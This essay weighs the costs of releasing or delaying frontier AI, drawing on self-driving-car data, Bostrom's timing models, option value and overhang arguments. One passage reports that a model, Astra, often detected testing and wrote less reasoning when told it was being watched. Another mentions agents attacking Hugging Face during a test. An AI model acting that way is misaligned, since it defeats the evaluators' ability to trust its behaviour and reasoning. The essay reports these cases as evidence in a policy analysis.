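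If that is right, a company can't justify a release just by showing that it would save more people than it killed. The company fails to help patients who die while it waits, but it helps to harm anyone who dies because the released model gave dangerous advice. Misuse falls in between, because a criminal does the harm with a tool the company supplied. The company is more to blame the more easily it could have foreseen the crime. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, would reject the distinction and compare the totals. Singer's principle doesn't require anyone to settle this dispute, because it creates no duty to help by doing something wrong in itself.

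The objection can't show that imposing a risk without consent is always wrong. An ambulance rushing to an emergency endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, but cities are right to run ambulances because the risk to each pedestrian is small, the drivers are trained, and any pedestrian may need an ambulance one day. Simpson and Müller (2015) argue similarly in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly, and that some would. A model release could fail this test even if it saved lives overall. If subscribers in rich countries got most of the benefit while small hospitals suffered most of the attacks, the hospitals would have a strong complaint.

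The strength of the objection also depends on what the company does with the model. It is strongest against publishing the weights, which nobody can take back, and weaker against offering a hosted model with good filters. It has almost no force against giving a charity a list of molecules that the company has checked. Sometimes the distinction between doing and allowing harm even favours action. If the company's own coding model wrote the flawed hospital software, the company helped create the danger, so it has a stronger duty than a bystander to help repair the software.

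### Helping without a general release

Even a company that has a duty to help can usually choose how, just as the man at the pond can fulfill his duty by throwing a lifebuoy if that gets the child out. The company could give the model only to the people who maintain hospital software, much as Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in Project Glasswing.

This defeats most arguments that a duty to help entails a duty of general release. The duty to help remains, though, and restricted access satisfies it only if the help arrives. Suppose the company admits 50 large organisations. Repairs will reach small clinics if those organisations maintain the software the clinics use, but clinics running old programs that nobody maintains will get nothing. On Singer's view, distance makes no difference, so a clinic in Malawi has as strong a claim as a hospital near the company's headquarters.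 The company might then have to admit more defenders or pay someone to do the repairs.

Restricted access works badly when the benefit depends on very many people using the model. A model that gives sound medical advice can help people who live days from the nearest doctor only if they can use it. If the advice is reliable and the model is of little use to criminals, Singer's principle supports opening it to everyone. If the model could also help someone make a weapon, the company might release a version that answers only medical questions, provided the limit is hard to get around.

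## What waiting costs

When a company holds back a useful capability, some people go without help they could have had. They are easy to overlook, because a patient who dies a year before a cure arrives looks like any other victim of an incurable disease. The case against delay is that there may be many of them. Self-driving cars offer the best evidence, because researchers predicted how many people would die if regulators waited for better cars, and others later measured how safely the cars drive.

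### A forecast for self-driving cars

In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017), researchers at RAND, compared three policies for the United States. The most permissive lets people buy driverless cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled road deaths in 500 scenarios, varying how quickly people replace their cars, how quickly driverless cars improve, how much people drive and whether ordinary cars also get safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, the most permissive policy saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions, and over 30 years in all of them.

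RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars. Buyers trust these more, so the cars reach 80% of miles in only 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

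Very little of that difference comes from the cars' small safety advantage at the start. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and if driverless cars had covered a tenth of the miles 10% more safely, they would have saved about 370 lives. The large numbers depend on two assumptions. The first is that cars improve as they drive more miles, so selling them early makes them better sooner. The second is that drivers take decades to replace their vehicles, so a late start delays every later stage of adoption. Someone who thinks a company could learn nearly as much from a small supervised fleet should expect waiting to cause fewer deaths, though the slow replacement of old cars means it would still cause many.

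Kalra herself thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than people and nearly perfect, because a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry. She also told Transport Topics, in *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, that nobody yet knew how to demonstrate that a car had reached a given level of safety. (Her husband ran a driverless-vehicle company, which RAND disclosed, adding that he had no influence on the work.)

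### What the cars did on the road

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since supplied most of the evidence. Waymo's own staff carried out the newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers.

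The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published an independent check as a preprint, which has not yet passed peer review. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 200 over that distance, so the cars' rate was 68% lower. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the cars had driven little, their rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

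The reduction in injury crashes is even larger, at 81%, but part of it is because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all operators, found that 28% of the driverless crashes in one comparison injured someone, against 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their figure to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap.

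Fifty million miles is also too few to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. They had none during the study, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having none. Waymo (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles, which is much stronger evidence, though it comes from the company.

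These results support the case against waiting for perfection. A regulator who had insisted on 75% fewer crashes would have kept Waymo's cars off the road, and people would have been hurt in crashes that those cars avoided. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of American state highway safety offices, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect machines to be flawless while accepting the toll of human driving.

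The results don't show that companies should have released the cars at RAND's 10% threshold. Waymo expanded slowly in Phoenix, from 74,000 driverless miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, and nobody measured what a mass release in 2020 would have done. Other companies fared worse. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, later dragged a pedestrian who had been thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues note that these two crashes were enough to shut down both programmes, which is roughly the backlash Kalra feared. The researchers could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because Cruise did not publish its mileage.

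### From cars to medicine

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen bluntly applied the argument to AI as a whole. He claimed that people will die if AI is slowed at all, and that preventing an AI that would have prevented deaths is a form of murder. Anyone who distinguishes killing from failing to save will reject the word "murder", but the deaths still count, and a developer who delays should be able to say roughly how many it expects.

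Amodei, whose company has delayed releasing models, suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thought this might bring treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, the end of most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan. He has said that his father died of an illness that became largely curable a few years later.

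His estimate is a conjecture, but suppose he is right and a cure that would arrive in 2060 without powerful AI would arrive in 2032 with it. A one-year delay would move the cure to 2033 and add one year of deaths from that disease, while a permanent ban would add 28 years of deaths.

### A break-even sum

About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lose 60 million lives. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of AI killing everyone by about 0.7 percentage points (60 million divided by 8.2 billion). It would therefore be worth it if it lowered the risk from 5% to 4%, but not if it lowered the risk only to 4.5%.

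AI could hardly prevent every death, and the required cut in risk shrinks in proportion to the share it could prevent:

| Share of deaths AI could prevent | Lives lost by a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 million | 0.73 percentage points (1 in 137) |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 points (1 in 273) |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 points (1 in 1,367) |
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.007 points (1 in 13,667) |

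Medicines need years of trials, so powerful AI might save few people in its first year. That slow start would postpone the deaths caused by waiting but not reduce their number. If treatments prevented 10% of deaths in the first year, 20% in the second and so on up to 50%, a year's delay would add 10% of a year's deaths in each of five years, for the same total of 30 million.

The calculation is much more favorable for short delays of a single model. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run lasts about two months. If that model would have prevented a thousandth of the world's deaths, which seems a generous estimate, a two-month delay would lead to about 10,000 deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 820,000 would offset them. Ten thousand deaths are still a terrible loss if the delay achieves nothing. Whether it achieves anything depends on how the developer uses the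 time and what its rivals do meanwhile.

The sum also counts all deaths equally. Most people who die in a given year are old, and someone saved from a heart attack at 80 might live another ten years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Counting years instead of lives lowers the top figure in the table from 0.73 points to about 0.18. If AI could also reverse ageing, as some expect, an 80-year-old would have as much to gain as a child, and this adjustment would no longer apply. The sum leaves out illness and poverty that AI might relieve, disasters short of extinction that it might cause, other dangers it might prevent, and everyone not yet born.

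### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most developed case against long delay. He uses "superintelligence", without a precise definition, for AI powerful enough to transform medicine and much else. Because about 170,000 people already die every day, he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to choose between a dangerous operation and a condition that will eventually kill him. He thinks this comparison is better than the one critics make between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

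In his simplest model, the only choice is between launching now and never launching. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. With superintelligent medicine, their death rate would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

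That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If AI would extend the average remaining life only to 60 years, the same calculation gives a limit of 33%. The figure also depends on adding up years regardless of who gets them. Bostrom notes that the risk can be read as the expected fraction of people who die, so under the simple model a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity would be worthwhile as long as the remaining 4% lived for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. His later models refine the simple one by assuming that each extra year matters less to someone who already expects many.

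A more useful model asks how long to wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a constant proportion each year. Write *m*₀ for the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ for the rate after it and *r* for the speed at which the risk falls. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has dropped to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). His formula gives these waiting times:

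| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

A long wait makes sense only when the risk is high and research lowers it at a moderate pace. If research lowers the risk fast, a short wait is enough, and if research hardly lowers it, waiting is pointless.

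Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It turns a 40-year life expectancy into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. Applied to 8.2 billion people, that is 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most deaths occur in old age, so few of the people now alive would die during a short wait. With the actual rate of about 0.73% in his formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to almost 12 years. The people now alive would be older and dying faster by then, so the answer is nearer a decade. He keeps the 2.5% rate in his more elaborate models, so their waiting times are probably too short as well.

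Even with this correction, those models support the point that a year of waiting can be worth more at one time than at another. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after a developer has a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly towards that capability and pausing before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a version of the model that includes tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

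People in different circumstances should want different launch dates. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore accept shorter delays. This is perhaps the strongest moral argument for speed, because the people who decide how long to wait tend to be healthy and comfortable.

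Bostrom doesn't use these models to recommend any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, leading to a sudden jump in capability when it ends, or a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about delay, that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He estimated that each second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses more than a hundred trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste no more than about 1% of the time available, while extinction would waste all of it.

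The two papers differ because of whom they count, not because of any facts about AI. The 2003 conclusion depends on counting everyone who might ever live, while the 2026 models include only people who already exist. On the earlier view, a year's delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by about one part in a billion. If only people now alive count, the cut must be about seven million times as large. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people has more reason to care about speed, since those people will miss the benefits if they die first.

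Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he calls abhorrent. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom apparently replied that he would not defend the existing-people view as the correct one, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and so is worth working out separately. In his preface to the online version, he says he had planned to analyse future people's interests too, but set that aside because the text was growing too long.

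Counting only existing people seems too narrow. It gives no weight to a child who will be born next year, yet nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to bury poison where that child will play. Counting every possible person equally is also hard to accept, because the interests of people who may never exist could outweigh those of the eight billion alive now, however much the delay harms them. Many people take a position in between. Even a modest weight on future generations makes a large difference when comparing the benefits and harms of waiting, because there could be so many of them.

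Waiting can be dangerous even if only humanity's long-term survival matters. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the risk that war, an engineered disease or something else destroys humanity first. In this model, humanity should wait as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than other dangers lower the chance of surviving that year. If those dangers amount to 0.1% a year, the work needs to raise the chance of a safe launch by only slightly more than 0.1% to justify the wait. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational to take.

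### How much more wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept to become richer. In his basic model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run it before stopping for good.

The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer (the curvature of utility). Suppose first that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times a year's consumption, so welfare starts at 6 units. A year of AI adds 0.1 units through growth but carries a 1% risk of extinction. At the start, that risk is an expected loss of only 0.06 units, so society should go ahead. As people grow richer they have more to lose, and the expected loss equals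 the gain when welfare reaches 10 units. This takes 40 years, by which time people are about 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction.

If each doubling of wealth adds only half as much welfare as the one before, society should stop after about four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run about a 4% risk of extinction. On this assumption, even limitless wealth would raise welfare only from 6 units to 7, so nobody should accept more than a one in seven chance of extinction to get it.

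A small change in an assumption that economists can't measure precisely therefore cuts the acceptable risk from 33% to 4%. The second assumption seems closer to how people feel about very large gains, since few would play Russian roulette to become 50 times richer. But Jones also considers an AI that lowers death rates, and as Bostrom notes, this greatly increases the risk worth accepting. People would then be risking death for a longer life, so the declining value of extra money matters little. Medicine therefore supports the case for speed much better than economic growth does.

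### Whether faster growth is safer

Jones treats speed and safety as opposed, at least while the AI is running. *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2020 and later revised with the economist Philip Trammell, argues that faster growth can make extinction less likely overall, for two reasons. Faster growth shortens the time a society spends at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer sooner, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more. In the paper's account, the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, so growing faster can get a society through the dangerous period.

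Suppose engineered diseases carry a 0.2% chance of extinction each year until good defences exist. If developing them takes 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If growth were twice as fast, the defences would arrive in 25 years and the total risk would fall to about 4.9%. Even if faster growth raised the yearly risk to 0.3%, the total would be only about 7.2%, but the benefit would disappear if the yearly risk doubled to 0.4%.

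The argument works when danger builds up over time, but fails when the danger comes from each new step, as it may with AI. If each generation of models carries its own chance of disaster, a developer that builds 20 generations in 10 years instead of 20 years takes just as many chances and has half as long to test each generation. Aschenbrenner and Trammell acknowledge that speed can increase the total risk if it adds enough danger or if governments respond badly enough.

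Their model also concerns the speed of technology in general, whereas an AI developer decides about one technology. Delaying an AI model that would mainly help to design vaccines prolongs the danger from disease, but delaying one that would mainly help to design diseases gives defences time to catch up, as long as work on vaccines continues.

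## The case for deliberately going slower

In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In a sentence that Reece (2026) quotes on his blog, they wrote that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks". Extra time is valuable only under certain conditions, and the full argument for going slower has four premises:

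1. Some of the harms that AI could do are irreversible.
2. People learn more about preventing those harms as time passes.
3. They will use the time that a slowdown gains to learn it.
4. Slowing down does not create equally serious dangers of its own.

### Irreversible harms

People can often stop a harm that they cannot undo. The Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* gives the example of Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded petrol, which poisoned people, and the refrigerant Freon, which damaged the ozone layer, until governments banned them. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, but the children whose brains were damaged by lead did not regain what they had lost.

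AI can cause both reversible and irreversible harm. A company whose chatbot gives bad tax advice can correct the model and pay compensation. But if a model helps someone release a contagious engineered virus, withdrawing the model won't stop the virus. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a still worse case, a permanent loss of human control over AI. People disagree widely about how likely that is, but the argument only requires that some irreversible harms be likely enough to matter.

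Irreversibility doesn't automatically favour delay, because, as the OECD points out, both the benefits and the costs of a decision can be irreversible. Nobody can bring back a patient who dies while a company waits. But the company can end a delay whenever it chooses, while no later decision can help after a large enough catastrophe.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, imagined a planner deciding whether to develop a wilderness without knowing how much people will later value it. The planner can put off building until next year, but can't restore the wilderness after building on it. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more has an extra reason to wait, even if indifferent to risk. Economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value, or option value for short. It exists only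 if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is something to learn.

Suppose a company has a finished model with a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of having a hidden flaw. Releasing it brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and does irreversible damage of 500 if it is flawed. The expected value of releasing it now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so if the company had to choose today between releasing the model and deleting it, it should release it.

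If the company instead spends six months testing the model, the benefit falls from 100 to 90. If the tests find the flaw, the company keeps the model back and gains nothing. The value of waiting depends on how good the tests are:

| Chance that the tests find a flaw | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 × 90 = 81 |
| 50% | 81 − 0.05 × 500 = 56 |
| 18% | 81 − 0.082 × 500 = 40 |
| 0% | 81 − 0.1 × 500 = 31 |

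Waiting is better than releasing now if the tests have more than an 18% chance of finding a flaw. If the company learns nothing from them, it only loses some of the benefit by waiting. Tests can also wrongly reject a safe model. If they find half of all flaws, waiting stops being worthwhile once they reject more than about a fifth of safe models.

The result also depends heavily on the damage being irreversible. If the company could withdraw a flawed model after damage of only 50, releasing now would be worth 85, more than waiting would be worth even with perfect tests. This is why it makes sense to release a photo-editing app early and fix the bugs later.

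Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls independent learning. This assumption often fails for AI, because developers learn a great deal from what users do with a model. If a flaw shows up only in use, the company learns nothing about it by keeping the model on a server for six months. It could instead release the model to a few hundred users first. That would limit the damage from a model that might give bad medical advice, but it works badly for one that might help build a biological weapon, because a single user could be enough to cause the harm.

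### Adopting a technology gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, a new technology makes productivity grow faster but may prove harmful, and society learns about the risk over time. Some sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back if the harm appears. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as evidence of safety accumulates.

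They also find that faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the damage the technology might do is large and grows in proportion to its productivity. Faster improvement increases the benefits, but it also means that the technology would soon do much more damage if it turned out badly. It is therefore more important to find out whether it is harmful before depending on it.

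In this model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology inefficiently when other people bear part of the damage. The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* concludes that a rule treating all sectors alike would help but generally wouldn't be enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the two economists tentatively favoured a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors. A government might, for example, let AI write advertisements years before letting it run the electricity grid.

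The model is about which sectors use a technology and when, so it supports slower use better than slower training. It also assumes that society learns about the risk over time, which is one of the disputed premises.

### How much weight to give a grave prediction

Nobody knows the probability that a model has a catastrophic flaw. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a rule for such cases in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979): when the stakes are very high, people should give more weight to predictions of doom than to predictions of bliss. He argued that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil, and that nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity.

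Jonas allowed that a leader might risk everything to avert a supreme evil, but never to gain a supreme good. How his rule applies to AI therefore depends on how one describes the benefits. Bostrom, who compares humanity to a patient with heart disease, treats ordinary death as an evil to avert. Jonas would presumably have replied that humanity has always survived disease, even though every individual dies.

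The standard objection to precaution is that doing nothing also has risks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a principle forbidding every step that might do serious harm would forbid everything, including doing nothing. A regulator who bans a vaccine-designing model because terrorists might misuse it accepts a greater risk from the next natural epidemic. The Oman Observer article adds that fears about AI should rest on more than speculation, since a pause delays the technology's benefits.

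This objection defeats a blanket ban on anything that might be dangerous, but not a rule that gives extra weight to permanent, worldwide harms over temporary or local ones. Applying that rule still requires evidence. Someone could claim that humanity will fail to stop an asteroid without advanced AI, and we can't use Jonas's rule to choose between two predictions of extinction without judging which is more likely.

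In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei took a position close to Sunstein's. He wanted limited rules while people learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones, and warned that regulation often backfires. By September he thought the evidence had become strong enough to justify slowing down.

### Whether protective knowledge keeps up

Safety researchers learn more over time, but the models they study keep changing. In an earlier essay, Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had convinced him that researchers were on the right track. He added that AI as a whole was further ahead than interpretability and advancing very quickly.

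Some methods of checking models have become less reliable. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that, about half the time, OpenAI's model Astra could detect that researchers were testing it, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Researchers also check a model by reading the reasoning it writes as it works, but Astra wrote much less when they told it that someone was reading.

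Researchers knew less about how to check Astra than they had known about simpler models because their methods lost their value as the models improved. The methods would have kept their value if the models had stayed the same, so this isn't evidence against the premise. Slower progress would give researchers more time to repair each method before the next model broke it.

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so Gan built a scenario from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It covers the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that surpasses top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, those 18 months carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. This is very pessimistic compared with surveys of AI researchers, which Gan notes have given median estimates of 5% to 10%. To match the group's judgment about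 a safer policy, he assumes that each month of safety research at the usual level removes about 8% of the later danger.

Gan counts both danger that builds up over time and danger that comes with each advance. Going slower adds to the first without reducing the second, so it makes catastrophe more likely if safety research achieves nothing. In his scenario, a research limit that stretches the 18 months to 30 would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

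In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, a government could pay for faster vaccine production and better air filters in public buildings while restricting AI models that can design viruses.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out an approach he calls "d/acc" in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" is short for acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines and secure software, and he distrusts plans that give a central authority the power to choose. In January 2025 he also suggested developing the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99%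 for a year or two in an emergency.

It is hard to tell which technologies are protective. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. Training models on human ratings began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Gan warns that safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable, so a rule requiring more safety research would be hard to enforce. Differential development is easiest to defend for things like air filters, which are very hard to use as weapons.

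### Whether anyone will use the time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the slowdown people proposed in 2023 made little sense then, because nobody could have used the extra time well. That year's models couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology.

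He describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He decided to act because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder named four uses for the time gained by going slower: running AI companies more competently ("operational excellence"), alignment, interpretability, and testing. He also wanted the public to have more time to debate how society should use AI.

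In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules that outside auditors could check. They also wanted governments to build up regulators and settle who would be liable for harm.

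No major laboratory paused. Some critics thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare their next large models anyway, so a pause would have changed little. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this view some support in April 2023 when he said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time.

Amodei is probably right that safety experiments on the models of 2023 would have taught researchers much less than experiments on today's. His argument is weaker when applied to laws and institutions. Inspectors can learn to audit a company, and engineers can secure its computers, before any model can deceive them. Amodei acknowledges that passing laws takes time, and Anthropic began working with embedded outside evaluators only in the autumn of 2026. If governments had started in 2023, more of these protections might have been ready. But governments might also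 have wasted the six months, since most officials had no recent disaster to worry about.

The researcher Katja Grace had argued for taking the idea seriously even earlier, in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (December 2022). She observed that many people who feared AI would kill everyone were trying to make it safe but had hardly considered slowing it down. She thought they had dismissed a slowdown as infeasible far too quickly, and that it could include ordinary actions such as researchers declining to work on the most dangerous projects. If persuading people and organising a slowdown take years, those who want one in 2026 needed to start well before they could prove it was necessary.

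The disagreement about when to pause depends partly on how much more productive safety research becomes and whether its early results stay useful. Gan illustrates this with a laboratory that can take a single 12-month pause during the 18 dangerous months. If early safety knowledge continues to protect later models, the laboratory should pause at once, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting helps appreciably only if research becomes that much more productive and half of the early knowledge also becomes useless. In that case, the best time to start is about nine months in, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 27%, while an immediate pause lowers it to 30%.

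Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that in 2023, research on weak models taught people little, and that what it did teach would not have carried over to stronger ones. Gan's scenario begins with much more capable models, so it can't show whether Amodei was right. It does show that waiting too long to pause can be dangerous. In its simplest version, a pause begun after about month 16 increases the risk, because the existing model is already dangerous and little dangerous development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

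How a company uses its chips during the pause matters just as much. If Gan's laboratory uses all its chips to serve customers, its safety knowledge grows at half the usual rate. If it moves the chips it was using to improve models into safety research, that knowledge grows at more than twice the usual rate. A company that announces a pause should therefore say what it will do with its chips.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that a year or two is much too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He also estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly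 higher. So a company can delay its next model noticeably without giving safety researchers much more time.

thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risks very small without explaining why he believes it. That is a fair criticism of the claim that a year or two will be enough. It is a weaker criticism of slowing down, because a year that removes only part of the risk can still be worth having.

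### Whether slowing down creates new dangers

The best-known objection of this kind concerns "overhang", the gap between the largest model developers are training and the largest they could train if they chose to and were allowed. The gap grows if chips keep improving during a pause. The sudden jump that Bostrom warned of would then leave developers with few intermediate models in which to spot problems.

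A commenter on the LessWrong post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* imagines a three-year pause during which a chip company releases three generations of chips, each four times as powerful as the last. A billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much computing power as before, which the commenter considers more than the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

How much this matters depends on what developers do after a pause. *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether they would return to their old rate of progress or catch up with where they would have been, and suggests something in between. Suppose a laboratory pauses for 12 months and then works twice as fast until it is back on its old schedule. It reaches a dangerous capability in month 21 instead of month 18. The pause has delayed the capability by only three months, and the laboratory has half as long to study each new model while it catches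 up.

This makes the pause less helpful, but not necessarily harmful. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes these two claims, and people who mention overhang often don't say which they mean. In the scenario Gan models, a 12-month pause at the beginning lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five points even if nobody learns anything, because the laboratory afterwards spends less time at the most dangerous levels. If nobody learns anything from a pause that begins after about month 13, it raises the risk. But Gan assumes that an advance is equally dangerous however quickly developers make it. If hurried advances are much more dangerous, as people who worry about overhang usually believe, even an early pause could increase the risk.

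Recent evidence doesn't settle whether AI's general capabilities would jump after a long pause on large training runs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reviews earlier work and finds that models sometimes improve suddenly at particular tasks, while their general capabilities tend not to jump. That is somewhat reassuring, but developers made this progress by steadily increasing computing power, and nobody has yet observed what happens when such a pause ends.

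*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the AI boom as the release of an overhang. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, and vast amounts of digital text were available for training. According to the article, the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the start of 2022. This supports the view that stored-up resources can make progress very fast once people have a reason to use them.

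By 2026 the spare capacity had become a shortage, so a pause would begin with few idle chips. When the pause ended, companies could still move chips from serving customers back to training. A long pause would probably discourage investors from paying for new chip factories, but a pause of a few months would hardly affect factories already under construction. Governments could reduce the remaining danger by limiting the size of the first training runs after a pause and raising the limit in steps.

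*Cruxes for overhang* and the DeepMind paper are about sudden progress, but a pause could go wrong in other ways. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a 2023 essay, argues that a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas only on weak models, and would drive other research underground or into countries with looser rules. The first objection was strong when GPT-4 was the best model available. It is less convincing now that researchers can study models capable of serious cyberattacks, though it would become more convincing again if they learned all they could from these models.

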